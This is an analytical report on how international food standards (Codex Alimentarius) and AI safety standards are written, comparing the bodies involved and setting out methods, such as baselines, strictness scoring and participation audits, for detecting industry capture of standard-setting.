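# Industry participation in setting international AI safety standards, and the risk of capture

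## How food standards and AI safety standards are made

An AI safety standard is an agreed document that sets requirements for an AI model, for tests of that model or for its developer's working methods. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Several bodies now write these standards, and most of them work with the companies whose models the standards will cover. The most important of these companies are the frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general-purpose models.

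Rule-makers invite industry to take part because developers have the models, the test results and many of the people who can interpret them. But a company may argue for requirements it already meets, and a rule-maker with no other source of information may be unable to tell that argument from a sound technical one.

Researchers call it capture when an industry steers a rule towards its own interest and away from the public's. AI standard-setting is too new to have produced much direct evidence of capture, but food standards have a longer record. The Codex Alimentarius Commission (Codex), a United Nations body, has written international food standards since the 1960s with company staff at its meetings, and researchers have studied who attended and what changed.

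### Codex, from proposal to adopted standard

Two UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO), founded Codex and still run it jointly. Under the statutes in FAO and WHO's *Codex Alimentarius Commission Procedural Manual* (2023), Codex has a double mandate to protect consumers' health and ensure fair practices in the food trade. The statutes do not rank these aims, which can conflict. For example, a low limit on drug residues in meat may protect consumers but may also shut an exporting country out of a market.

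Any state that belongs to FAO or WHO may join the Codex Alimentarius Commission, as may regional organisations such as the European Union. Each member has one vote, but when the EU votes in place of its member states, it casts one vote for each of them present. A member sends a national delegation, which consists of one representative and any alternates and advisers the government chooses to add. A designated alternate may speak and vote for the delegation. An adviser may speak on a particular point if the chair agrees, and may vote only when standing in for the representative. The rules of procedure do not stop a government from giving one of these places to a company employee. Members should, as far as possible, send specialists active in the field to committees, and many company employees fit that description.

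Trade associations also attend as observers, which may speak and submit comments but not vote. *Does industry have a strong say in Codex?*, published by Codex Alimentarius, counts over 160 international non-governmental organisations, representing consumers or industry, and more than 60 intergovernmental ones that can take part this way. It says that delegations named by governments take the final decisions. That is accurate about votes but leaves out a good deal about influence, since one company can have an adviser in a national delegation and be represented by a trade association among the observers at the same meeting.

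The full Commission normally meets once a year. Committees do the detailed drafting, some for a single group of foods and others for subjects that apply across foods, such as additives, hygiene or pesticide residues. A host government pays each committee's running costs and appoints its chair. Delegations and observers pay their own costs, though developing countries receive some help. Between meetings, electronic working groups do much of the work. Codex Alimentarius' *Publications* page explains that members and observers can contribute to a text through these groups without travelling to the committee. A company's wording can therefore enter a draft well before the delegates meet to discuss it.

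A proposal normally comes from a government or a committee, with a project document on the purpose, scope and relevance of the new text. It then goes through eight steps:

1. The Commission approves the work and assigns it to a committee, after a review by its Executive Committee.
2. The Secretariat arranges for someone to write a proposed draft.
3. Governments and observers comment on it.
4. The committee revises the text in the light of the comments.
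5. The Commission decides whether to adopt it as a draft standard.
6. Governments and observers comment again.
7. The committee considers the text again.
8. The Commission adopts it as a Codex standard.

The Commission can skip Steps 6 and 7 by a two-thirds vote if the committee recommends it. It can also send a draft back to an earlier step or hold it at Step 8. Texts can take several years to develop, according to Codex Alimentarius' *About Codex texts*. The long process helps anyone who wants to trace influence, because it produces two rounds of comments, successive drafts and a report of each session. The reports must include minority views if a member asks for that.

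The Commission must make every effort to adopt a standard by consensus. It may vote only once those efforts have failed, and a majority of the votes cast then decides. At its 2022 session, the Commission voted to move residue limits for zilpaterol, a drug that farmers give to cattle to increase muscle, through Step 5. The chair, Steve Wearne, then consulted nearly 90 members in search of a consensus on final adoption, according to a law firm's blog (Leprêtre, 2024). He found none, and the Commission decided the question by a second vote in 2023. Most texts never come to a vote. More typical of Codex's work are the guidelines on *Campylobacter* and *Salmonella* in chicken meat and on *Listeria* in certain foods, whose approval *Codex adopts standards on chicken meat and allergen labeling* (Whitworth, 2026) reported in July 2026.

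The Commission's standards get much of their weight from outside scientific advice and from trade law. FAO and WHO convene separate expert bodies, JECFA for additives and veterinary drugs and JMPR for pesticide residues, to estimate the risks. Codex then decides how much risk to accept. A Codex text isn't binding until a government writes it into national law, but Codex standards serve as reference points in trade disputes under two World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements, according to Codex Alimentarius' *History*.

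### Standards, benchmarks and capability thresholds

In AI, the word "standard" is used for many kinds of document. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, complains that it is often unclear what people mean by it. This confusion has practical consequences because different people write each kind of document.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard in the strict sense. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work (policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits), and an outside auditor can certify that the organisation meets them. A company can be certified without anyone having measured what its models can do.

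A benchmark measures that with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and academic partners released in 2024, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. A high score has no consequences unless someone has set them beforehand.

A capability threshold is that kind of decision. It states the level of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. Labs set their own thresholds in published policies called safety frameworks. In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI set one threshold at a model that could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A benchmark score can be part of the evidence that a model has reached the threshold, but someone still has to judge what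 counts as "meaningful" help.

Legislators also use a different kind of threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that US bills often define the models they cover by the amount of computation used to train them, a proxy for size and cost. This threshold determines who falls under a law but not whether a given model is dangerous.

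Codex adopts methods of laboratory analysis, which are roughly equivalent to benchmarks, and maximum residue limits, which are roughly equivalent to thresholds. Both go through the same intergovernmental procedure. In AI, academics and companies write most of the benchmarks, while the labs write the thresholds in their own safety frameworks. Residue limits are also easier to check, because they are set in milligrams per kilogram and laboratories in two countries can verify each other's results. There is no comparable unit for measuring how much an AI model helps a novice.

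### The bodies that write for AI

The closest thing to a worldwide AI standards committee is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a joint subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which are both private institutions. Fort explains that the subcommittee is made up of national delegations with equal votes. Codex has a similar structure, but its members are governments, while SC 42's are national standards bodies, many of them private associations. A company takes part by joining its national body's committee. SC 42 has published standards and reports on terminology, the robustness of neural networks and risk management. Fort finds the process too slow for such a fast-moving field, since standards are typically revised every five years. Fort also points out that most of the texts are behind a paywall, so outsiders may have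 to buy a standard to find out how strict it is.

Europe has its own committee, JTC 21, which the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC run jointly. Here too, companies take part through national standards bodies, which vote on the finished text. Some European consumer and trade union organisations may take part without a vote. JTC 21 differs in that EU law gives its standards a formal role. The European Commission asked for standards to support the EU AI Act, chiefly its rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring or credit scoring. Once the Commission cites one of these standards, it becomes a harmonised standard, and authorities presume that a firm following it complies with the parts of the Act that it covers.

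The EU took another route for general-purpose models, the kind that frontier labs build. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, appointed independent experts to chair working groups and write a Code of Practice. The experts wrote all the drafts, and close to a thousand participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments could comment on them. Model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. The experts finished the Code in July 2025, and the Commission and the member states endorsed it. Developers then chose whether to sign. CSIS compared the Code's safety and security chapter with six US state bills, a set of voluntary company commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. All of them share a common core of a published safety framework, a risk assessment and measures to reduce the risks.

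Governments also cooperate through their AI institutes. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began in 2024, was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) around the time of a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The United Kingdom became its coordinator at that meeting, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. UK AISI (2026), the British institute, lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. Companies cannot join, but industry representatives attended the San Diego talks, which NIST (2026) reports produced a "preliminary consensus" on testing methods. The network's fullest product so far is NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation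 of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice document on how to choose and run tests. Fort had hoped for more in 2024, arguing that a small group of like-minded governments was the best place to agree on safety thresholds for frontier models.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, does this work. NIST does not usually issue binding rules. For AI, it is trying out a process it calls "zero drafts". It asks the public which topics need a standard, publishes a concept paper and then a draft, revises the draft as comments arrive, and gives it to a private standards organisation, which may change it further. NIST publishes every submission, so anyone can compare what a company asked for with what the agency wrote. In the summer of 2026, NIST took comments on a draft about public documentation for AI models.

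NIST also houses the government's AI testing centre. Founded as the US AI Safety Institute, it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. It has voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. Much like Codex, it has two aims. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the centre evaluates risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it also serves as industry's main point of contact in the government and represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. Codex at least has to reconcile its aims among governments with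 opposed trade interests, while CAISSI answers only to the US government.

The centre is also small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. According to the story, the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, and two anonymous former officials said that staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. On 24 November, however, the centre released a draft for comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability that a person gains from using a model, and thresholds like OpenAI's are based on it. Comments are open until 22 February 2027. The labs run uplift tests on their own models, so they have an obvious interest in what the final version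 recommends.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Only companies that develop frontier models can be members, and the members govern it. It publishes non-binding technical reports and briefs on matters such as safety frameworks and testing. CSIS observes that the state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirror industry practice, so what the labs agree on now may still be a fair guide to what legislatures later require of them.

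| Body | Who may join | Who decides | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | States in FAO or WHO, and the EU; consumer and industry organisations as observers | Government delegations, by consensus or, failing that, by majority vote | Voluntary food standards, guidelines and codes of practice, with a role in WTO disputes |
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | National standards bodies; companies through them | National bodies, with equal votes | Voluntary international standards, mostly for sale |
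| JTC 21 | European national standards bodies; companies through them | National bodies vote on the text; the European Commission decides whether to cite it | European standards, some of which give a presumption of compliance with the AI Act |
| Drafters of the EU Code of Practice | Experts whom the AI Office appointed; companies and others as commenters | The experts drafted; the Commission and member states endorsed | One voluntary code for general-purpose models |
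| NAAIMES | AI institutes of nine countries and the EU | The member institutes | Best-practice documents on testing |
| NIST and CAISSI | Anyone may comment; labs sign testing agreements | NIST, for its own texts; private bodies, for any standard that follows | Draft standards, guidelines and model evaluations |
| Frontier Model Forum | Companies that develop frontier models | The member companies | Technical reports and briefs |

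No AI body yet combines Codex's government membership, its separate expert bodies and its status under a trade treaty. NAAIMES has governments and technical staff, but it is not named in any treaty and most countries are not members. SC 42 has broad membership and might gain some standing from the WTO's general rule on international standards, but governments do not control its votes and it has no counterpart to JECFA. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, has the government membership and has tried to move into AI standards. Fort reports that critics say its procedures are too lax and let through weak or politically motivated proposals, and that several important participants, including some major US companies, have dropped out. A body that depends on the labs for its expertise would have trouble surviving if they dropped out too.

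## Deciding what evidence would show capture

The modern theory of capture goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its own regulation and benefits most from it. A government can offer an industry money, but a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it, so established firms often do better if the government keeps newcomers out. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that the article has become the standard reference for regulatory capture, although Stigler never used that phrase in it.

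One of Stigler's cases is the limits that US states set on truck weight. Every state had them by the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-distance freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler compared the states and found tighter limits where the average rail haul was short, which is where trucks competed most with railways. Limits were looser where farms had many trucks and where more of the roads had a good surface. Heavy trucks damage poor roads, so states also had a reason to limit weight that was unrelated to protecting railways. A rule that suits an industry may also suit the public, so the fit alone doesn't prove that the industry obtained the rule.

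Later writers have used "capture" both more broadly and more narrowly. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) describes a broad sense in which capture is any process by which special interests affect what the state does, which includes nearly all lobbying. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) uses a narrower definition, in which the shift towards the industry's interest must be consistent or repeated and come about "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Intent is hard to document, and a company can shift a rule in its favour while sincerely believing its own data. A workable test can leave out intent and look for what the industry did and what effect it had.

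Suppose a committee plans to require a certain test for dangerous biological skills, a lab objects that the test is unreliable, and the committee drops it. If the lab is right, it has contributed useful expertise. If the committee had already decided to drop the test because academics had found the same flaw, the objection had no influence. It is capture only if the objection changed the outcome and left the public worse off, perhaps because the lab held back results in which the test worked. An observer who sees only the objection and the final text cannot tell which of these happened.

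Expertise and capture can also come from the same activity. *Regulatory Capture and Quality* presents a formal model in which an industry can influence a rule-maker in two ways. One only pulls the rule-maker's preferences towards the industry's, while the other also produces information that improves the rule. In the model, the hope of influence gives the industry a reason to produce more information, so complete immunity from capture is not generally the best arrangement. A standards body that excluded the labs would be safer from their persuasion but might lose their test results.

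### Information capture and representational capture

Berman (2017), in *Industry, Regulatory Capture and Transnational Standard Setting*, applies the idea of capture to bodies such as Codex and distinguishes two kinds, both usually legal. Information capture happens when rule-makers rely on information from an industry that knows more than they do, which tilts the standard in the industry's favor. Representational capture happens when participation is unbalanced, so rule-makers hear mainly from one side.

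Berman's Codex example is the labelling of genetically modified food, which members debated for twenty years before the consumer groups' view prevailed. Berman says that most of the opposition "plausibly" reflects the power of the biotechnology and food industries. The caution is right, because governments whose farmers grew such crops had their own reasons to oppose a label.

### A baseline, a shift and a cause

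To show capture, someone has to say what rule would have served the public, establish that the actual rule departs from it in the industry's favour, and trace the departure to something the industry did.

The first task is hard because people disagree about the public interest. Engstrom (2013) objects that the usual definition of capture assumes we already know what it is. Carpenter, writing in the online magazine ProMarket, suggests looking to the laws that a legislature has passed. On his definition, capture happens when special interests shape policy to suit the industry instead of the law's purpose, and it can be weak, intermediate or strong. This works best when the law has one clear purpose. Codex has two unranked aims, so a delegate can defend a lax residue limit as fair trade. Many AI standards have no statute behind them, and experts disagree about what AI rules are for. *How Do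 AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports 17 interviews in which specialists named 14 different goals for regulating general-purpose AI. Only preventing harm came up in most of the interviews.

A practical substitute is a baseline that someone outside the industry wrote before the bargaining began, such as an independent risk assessment or a first draft by people the industry did not choose. Neither is neutral, since companies may have talked to the drafters beforehand. An analyst can repeat the comparison with a second baseline to see whether the verdict depends on which baseline is used.

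Showing that industry caused a change is harder still. Researchers have often found that rules correlate with what the regulated industry wanted, but *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, treats this as well short of proof. Better evidence would be a company's request that came before the change, that no government or independent expert had also made, and that the drafters adopted in the company's own words. The analyst also needs to know which requests failed. If companies asked for forty changes and got four, listing only the four would overstate their power.

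Official acknowledgement of a comment is poor evidence that the comment had influence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by Love of 854 US federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of the agencies' citations of public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love attributes this to agencies citing comments partly to build a record they can defend in court.

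### Scoring strictness

A standard can become weaker without any change in its headline number. Five parts of it are worth comparing separately:

| Part | What to compare | Example of a looser AI standard |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which models, companies and uses it covers | It exempts models that a lab uses only internally |
| Limit | The level at which a duty begins | Safeguards begin when a model helps experts, not when it helps novices |
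| Evidence required | What a developer must produce | A written assurance replaces test results |
| Independent checking | Who verifies the evidence, and with what access | The developer's own staff do the checking |
| Consequences | What happens after a failure | The developer must explain the failure but may still release the model |

To compare two drafts, a reader can score each of the five parts +1 if the later draft demands more, 0 if it demands the same and −1 if it demands less. Two readers should do this separately before they compare notes. The total is less useful than the five scores because changes can cancel out. For example, a new draft might lower the level of danger at which safeguards begin (+1) but let each developer choose its own test for that level (−1). These scores add up to zero, even though a developer can now choose a test that its model will pass.

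Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that industry had tried to narrow the scope of the EU AI Act by widening an exemption for open-source models and raising the computation threshold so that fewer models counted as advanced. A researcher studying food standards can often concentrate on the residue limit, but an AI standard may contain no number, which makes the other four parts more important.

### Votes, vetoes and data

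A hypothetical case helps to compare the ways an industry might move a limit. Five blocs of countries, with one vote each, must agree on a maximum residue. They want 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 milligrams per kilogram, and a higher figure is laxer. If each bloc votes for whichever of two proposals is closer to its own figure, the median, 6, beats every alternative. Against 8, for example, it wins the votes of the blocs at 2, 4 and 6.

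The industry now persuades two more delegations to attend and vote for 10. The median of the seven votes is 8, and anyone who reads the attendance list can see the two new delegations.

Suppose instead that the industry sends nobody but supplies the only safety study, which makes the substance look less harmful, and every bloc raises its figure by 3. The median is now 9, which is laxer than the two extra votes could make it. The attendance list is the same as before.

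| Case | What the blocs want | Result by majority | What the laxest bloc can hold out for under consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No industry action | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Two more delegations at 10 | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 10, 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Industry data, no extra delegations | 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 | 9 | 13 |

The last column assumes that no limit exists yet and that the substance stays on sale if the talks fail. Failure then hurts the strict blocs most, so the laxest bloc can block anything below its own figure. One veto is enough for that, so extra delegations at 10 add nothing. Strict blocs gain the advantage if countries can keep their own strict limits while the talks drag on, because they can then block a lax standard without giving up those limits. Codex can also fall back on a vote, which weakens anyone's threat to hold out.

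The effect of company advisers also depends on which delegations they join, and a headcount would not show this. If they persuade the bloc asking for 8 to ask for 10, the median stays at 6, but if they persuade the bloc asking for 4 to ask for 10, the median rises to 8.

The size of the shift is an assumption. If the study had moved each bloc by only 1, the median would have been 7, and the extra votes would have mattered more. If the study is right that the substance is safer than the blocs had thought, 9 may be the better limit and the industry has done the public a service, but only someone who can check or repeat the study can tell. Headcounts can therefore miss the strongest channel of influence, particularly where companies supply most of the data, as they often do in food safety, or control access to what is being tested, as AI labs do.

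### How researchers have looked for capture in AI

Tran and colleagues tried to observe information capture directly by examining the evidence that reaches US regulators. They collected 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. Among comments of equal length, those from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. The researchers found little evidence that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

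That is a useful check on a common suspicion, but it covers only what commenters chose to cite in public. The count would not include a lab's unpublished test results or a private briefing. Separating businesses from trade associations also understates how often industry cites sources, because the associations, which typically represent the same firms, cited legal sources at more than three times the businesses' rate.

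Wei and colleagues relied on interviews because much industry influence happens in private. In January and February 2024 they interviewed 17 people, mostly American specialists from government, universities and civil society. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They sorted industry influence into direct channels, such as advocacy, job offers and control of information, and indirect channels through academics, the media or private standards bodies.

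Agenda-setting, which means steering which problems and remedies officials consider at all, came up in 15 interviews. Advocacy came up in 13, the capture of academic research in 10, and information management, which means withholding facts or releasing only the convenient ones, in 9. Some interviewees worried that the labs' published safety policies were setting the agenda by becoming the default model for regulation. Agenda-setting is especially hard to detect by comparing drafts, because the stricter option may never appear in the first draft.

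These figures count interviews in which a channel came up as important, and do not measure how much any rule changed. The sample was small and not random, and the interviewers showed interviewees a table of channels before asking which mattered. The study describes early 2024, when the United States had no general-purpose AI regulation in force. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy had been captured, though many were uneasy about how much influence industry had.

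Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, used news reports instead. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. Two researchers labelled each of 100 articles. Twenty-five came from a collection of stories the team had chosen because they concerned capture, and 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three AI summits and the final EU AI Act negotiations. The team counted 249 instances of the mechanisms. The most common involved framing public debate and either breaking existing laws or interpreting them in contested ways.

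The results depended heavily on which articles the team read. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from its own collection but in only 3% of the Reuters reports. The labels also left a lot of room for judgement. Before discussion, the two readers chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by reviewing the evidence together and dropped labels they could not agree on.

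Birhane and colleagues say that their results cannot establish any effect on regulation, so the data do not support their call for policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. Their taxonomy classifies conduct, and some of that conduct, such as standard-setting by a consortium without other stakeholders, could produce either a strict standard or a lax one. The taxonomy is therefore more useful as a checklist of where to look for capture than as evidence of it.

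### Weaker rules, or stricter rules for rivals

Most of the specialists whom Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that capture would bring weak AI rules or none. Stigler's theory suggests that the leading labs might welcome strict rules that would keep competitors out. Only three interviewees discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One gave a reason specific to early 2024, that developers' products were not yet commercially successful. The other thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars.

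Drug approval offers a clear case of strict standards that suited the companies that helped write them. The International Conference on Harmonization brought together drug regulators and the patented-drug industry from the United States, the European Union and Japan to write standards for approving new medicines. Regulators later applied these standards to generic drugs too. According to Berman, experts consider this scientifically unjustified, and it imposes heavy costs on generic manufacturers, which had no part in writing the standards. Non-commercial developers of drugs for neglected tropical diseases have also had to follow them, and have produced fewer drugs as a result. Berman allows that this reduction may have been unintended.

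But a burden on small firms is not enough to show capture. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports Sam Peltzman's point that rules can improve safety on balance and still favour large companies. US drug approval, for example, is expensive, and large firms can bear the expense more easily. Politics can also favour small firms. Stigler found that the US oil import programme of 1959 gave the smallest refineries quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest only 3.8%.

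Both predictions can also be true of the same standard. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do, which costs them little and forces competitors to match them. Such a rule would be easy for a frontier lab to meet and expensive for a newcomer. To detect this, an analyst has to check which companies already met each requirement when they argued for it, and whether the requirement makes anyone safer.

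Opponents of AI regulation make the incumbency argument too. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that companies such as Google and Facebook are likely to shape any technology-specific rules, and that legislators should mostly leave AI to general laws, such as those on fraud and injury. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, borrows the story of the "bootleggers and Baptists", in which moral campaigners and illegal sellers both gained from a ban on alcohol. In its version, campaigners draw lawmakers' attention to the harms of AI, and industry lobbyists then shape the rules to their advantage.

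These predictions are reasonable, but they need the same proof as a claim that the labs have weakened a rule. People who allege capture may also have their own interests. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, a study of rulemaking at the US Food and Drug Administration, found that interest groups were more likely to call a rule captured when they had not got what they wanted. Wei and colleagues also question whether some companies' accusations about AI policy are sincere.

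Leaving the work to private bodies does not remove the risk of capture. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues against a central government regulator, partly on political grounds, and proposes that competing private organisations certify developers under government oversight. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over what their users do. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, and they would need to be strong because developers could choose the least demanding certifier.

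## Counting who takes part

Attendance is the easiest part of industry influence to measure, and much of the research on Codex starts with it. It is relevant to what Berman calls representational capture, meaning unbalanced participation. A count can establish who had the opportunity to change a rule and who was absent, but it cannot prove that anyone changed one.

### How to audit a committee

An audit of participation starts with a list of names. Codex lists every participant, with their delegation and employer, at the end of each session report, which anyone can download. Some national standards bodies also publish the membership of their AI committees. CEN and CENELEC do not publish the members of JTC 21, and their code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who else attended a meeting or who those people work for.

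The auditor then enters one row for each person at each meeting, to count people and attendances separately. A company that sends the same toxicologist to five meetings has five attendances, as does a consumer group that sends five volunteers to one meeting each, but none of the volunteers will know the history of the text as well as the toxicologist does.

Every row needs a category, and the totals depend heavily on how the auditor defines the categories. Boatwright, Lawrence and colleagues (2021), in *The Politics of Regulating Foods for Infants and Young Children*, counted consumer organisations as industry if companies sponsored them, and put academics, lawyers and people of unknown affiliation in a residual group. Consultants are harder to place because they seldom name their clients. It is best to give them their own category and publish the totals with and without them.

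Delegates and observers also need separate columns, because only a delegate can help to decide how a country votes.

An organisation's name may reveal little about who funds it. International Special Dietary Foods Industries, the trade association for baby food companies at Codex, consists of 22 smaller associations. In 2020, Nestlé belonged to all 22, Abbott to 19 and Danone to 17. A former Coca-Cola executive founded the International Life Sciences Institute, whose name suggests a research centre. Its staff have sat in the Japanese and Mexican delegations as well as among the observers.

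People also move between industry and government or academia. One participant on the Codex nutrition committee represented a Russian business federation in 2016 and the Russian government from 2017 to 2019. Another represented the University of São Paulo in 2010, the International Life Sciences Institute from 2012 to 2014, and the university again from 2015. An auditor who records only current employers would class both as independent of industry in 2017. Recording earlier employers too solves this, but the auditor then has to decide how many years to go back.

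### The Codex counts

*Cracking the Codex*, a report written for Britain's National Food Alliance and endorsed by 47 public interest groups, covered every Codex committee that met between 1989 and 1991. Avery gives its main results in *Diet for a Corporate Planet*. Industry made up 26% of all participants, but its share was higher on the more contentious committees: a third on pesticide residues, 41% on additives and contaminants, and 47% on nutrition and foods for special diets. Of the 660 people who represented industry, 445 sat in national delegations. Nestlé had 30 people in national delegations, while only 22 of the 105 participating countries sent more than 30 people.

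Industry and government representatives defended the practice. A Nestlé spokesperson told Avery that it was logical for governments to seek help from the world's largest food company. Marvin Norcross, the US delegate to the committee on veterinary drugs, said that many scientists in American delegations were there for their expertise and "just happen to be from industry". This reasonably explains why companies were present, but it does less to explain why governments invited so few other outsiders. Of the non-governmental members of national delegations, 81% came from industry and 1% from public interest groups.

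Boatwright and colleagues counted the nutrition committee's participants again for 2015 to 2019, when the committee was revising the standard for follow-up formula, a milk product for children older than six months. An average session had about 221 national delegates, of whom 63 (28.5%) came from industry and 2.4 (1.1%) from civil society. Government ministries supplied 59%, with health ministries in the minority. Industry made up 70.8% of the observers.

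Industry was also concentrated in certain delegations. Boatwright and colleagues found at least four whose only delegate came from a food company or trade body. They say that 74 countries sent delegations in which at least half the members came from industry. Since an average of 68 countries attended each session, the figure probably counts some countries several times over the five years.

Data for the same committee over a longer period look less alarming. Private interests averaged 42% of everyone present across its eleven sessions from 2009 to 2019, so public institutions were in the majority. But 30 of the 37 members that attended at least nine of those sessions had private-sector people in their delegations. Private interests averaged 73% of the French delegation and 68% of the German one.

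The shares of 28.5%, 70.8% and 42% have different denominators, so they need not conflict. Industry sent 77 observers to the 2017 session and 99 to the 2018 session. If these were 70.8% of all observers, and each session had the average number of delegates, industry made up between 42% and 45% of all attendees, which is close to the longer run of data. The 47% from 1989 to 1991 is also a share of all attendees. Industry's share has probably fallen by only a few percentage points since then, not by more than a third, as a comparison with the later 28.5% would suggest.

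The committee on food labelling has had fewer industry delegates than the nutrition committee, though the total number of delegates was about the same. Boatwright, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Politics of Food Regulation and Public Health*, studied the labelling committee's work on front-of-pack nutrition labels from 2016 to 2023. On average, 34 delegates (16.1%) came from industry and two (0.9%) from civil society. The nutrition committee was deciding what a few companies could put into a particular product, which gave those companies a strong reason to attend.

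The abstract of the labelling study gives industry's share of observers as 84.2%, a figure other writers may well repeat, but the results section gives 63.1%. The abstract's figures appear to be average headcounts misprinted as percentages. It gives 12.2% for civil society, compared with 9.1% in the results, and 84.2 and 12.2 people would be 63.1% and 9.1% of the same group of about 133 observers. The abstract's percentages would also leave less than 4% for intergovernmental organisations, which have 27.8% in the results. The 63.1% figure is therefore safer, though the article also says that industry outnumbered every other category by at least four to one in every year except 2017, which is hard to reconcile with either figure. An exact share would require a recount from the session reports.

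| Committee and years | Industry share of delegates | Industry share of observers | Industry share of everyone present |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Codex committees, 1989–1991 | – | – | 26% |
| Nutrition, 1989–1991 | – | – | 47% |
| Nutrition, 2009–2019 | – | – | 42% |
| Nutrition, 2015–2019 | 28.5% | 70.8% | 42–45% (calculated) |
| Labelling, 2016–2023 | 16.1% | 63.1% | about 34% (calculated) |

Counting organisations instead of people changes the result again. *Increasing the public health voice in global decision-making on nutrition labelling* reports 225 accredited Codex observers, of which 140 represent industry and 13 represent public interests. Accredited organisations don't always attend, however. Seven industry organisations attended all five labelling committee sessions in the study. No civil society organisation did, though three attended three sessions each. Travel costs may not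 be the only reason, because when the 2021 session was held online, attendance rose by about half in most categories but civil society's did not. Small organisations may be short of staff time as well as money.

Large companies can also have people in many delegations at once. Over the same years, Abbott had people in 17 national delegations to the labelling committee, Coca-Cola in 16 and Nestlé in ten. Boatwright and colleagues think this suggests coordination between delegations. It could also happen without any plan, if each government invited the local branch of a large food company. A participant list cannot distinguish between these explanations, but emails or matching comments from several countries would help.

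### JTC 21

The best-known count for the European AI committee is in *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025 by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying. The committee's secretariat did not answer a request for an official list of members, so the group searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", added people whom others' posts clearly described as members, and found a few more through conference profiles and similar pages.

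The resulting list named 143 people. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies employed 24, together 55% of the total. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, 13 (9%) came from civil society, and the remaining 29 had other roles. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, most of which had only one person on the committee. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

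Counting previous employers also makes a noticeable difference. The group found six former long-time IBM employees on the committee, in addition to the four current ones, and at least one current Google employee and two recent former ones. Kroet's Euronews article *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* combined the Google figures into "at least three from Google".

The European Commission did not dispute that industry was in the majority. It told Corporate Europe Observatory that this was a "functional feature" of highly technical standards, and that civil society had far more experts on this committee than on those for other product safety laws. It also said the committee had more than 200 experts but that no official statistics existed. The Commission stressed to Kroet that it would assess the finished standards before citing them, and that member states and the European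 Parliament could object.

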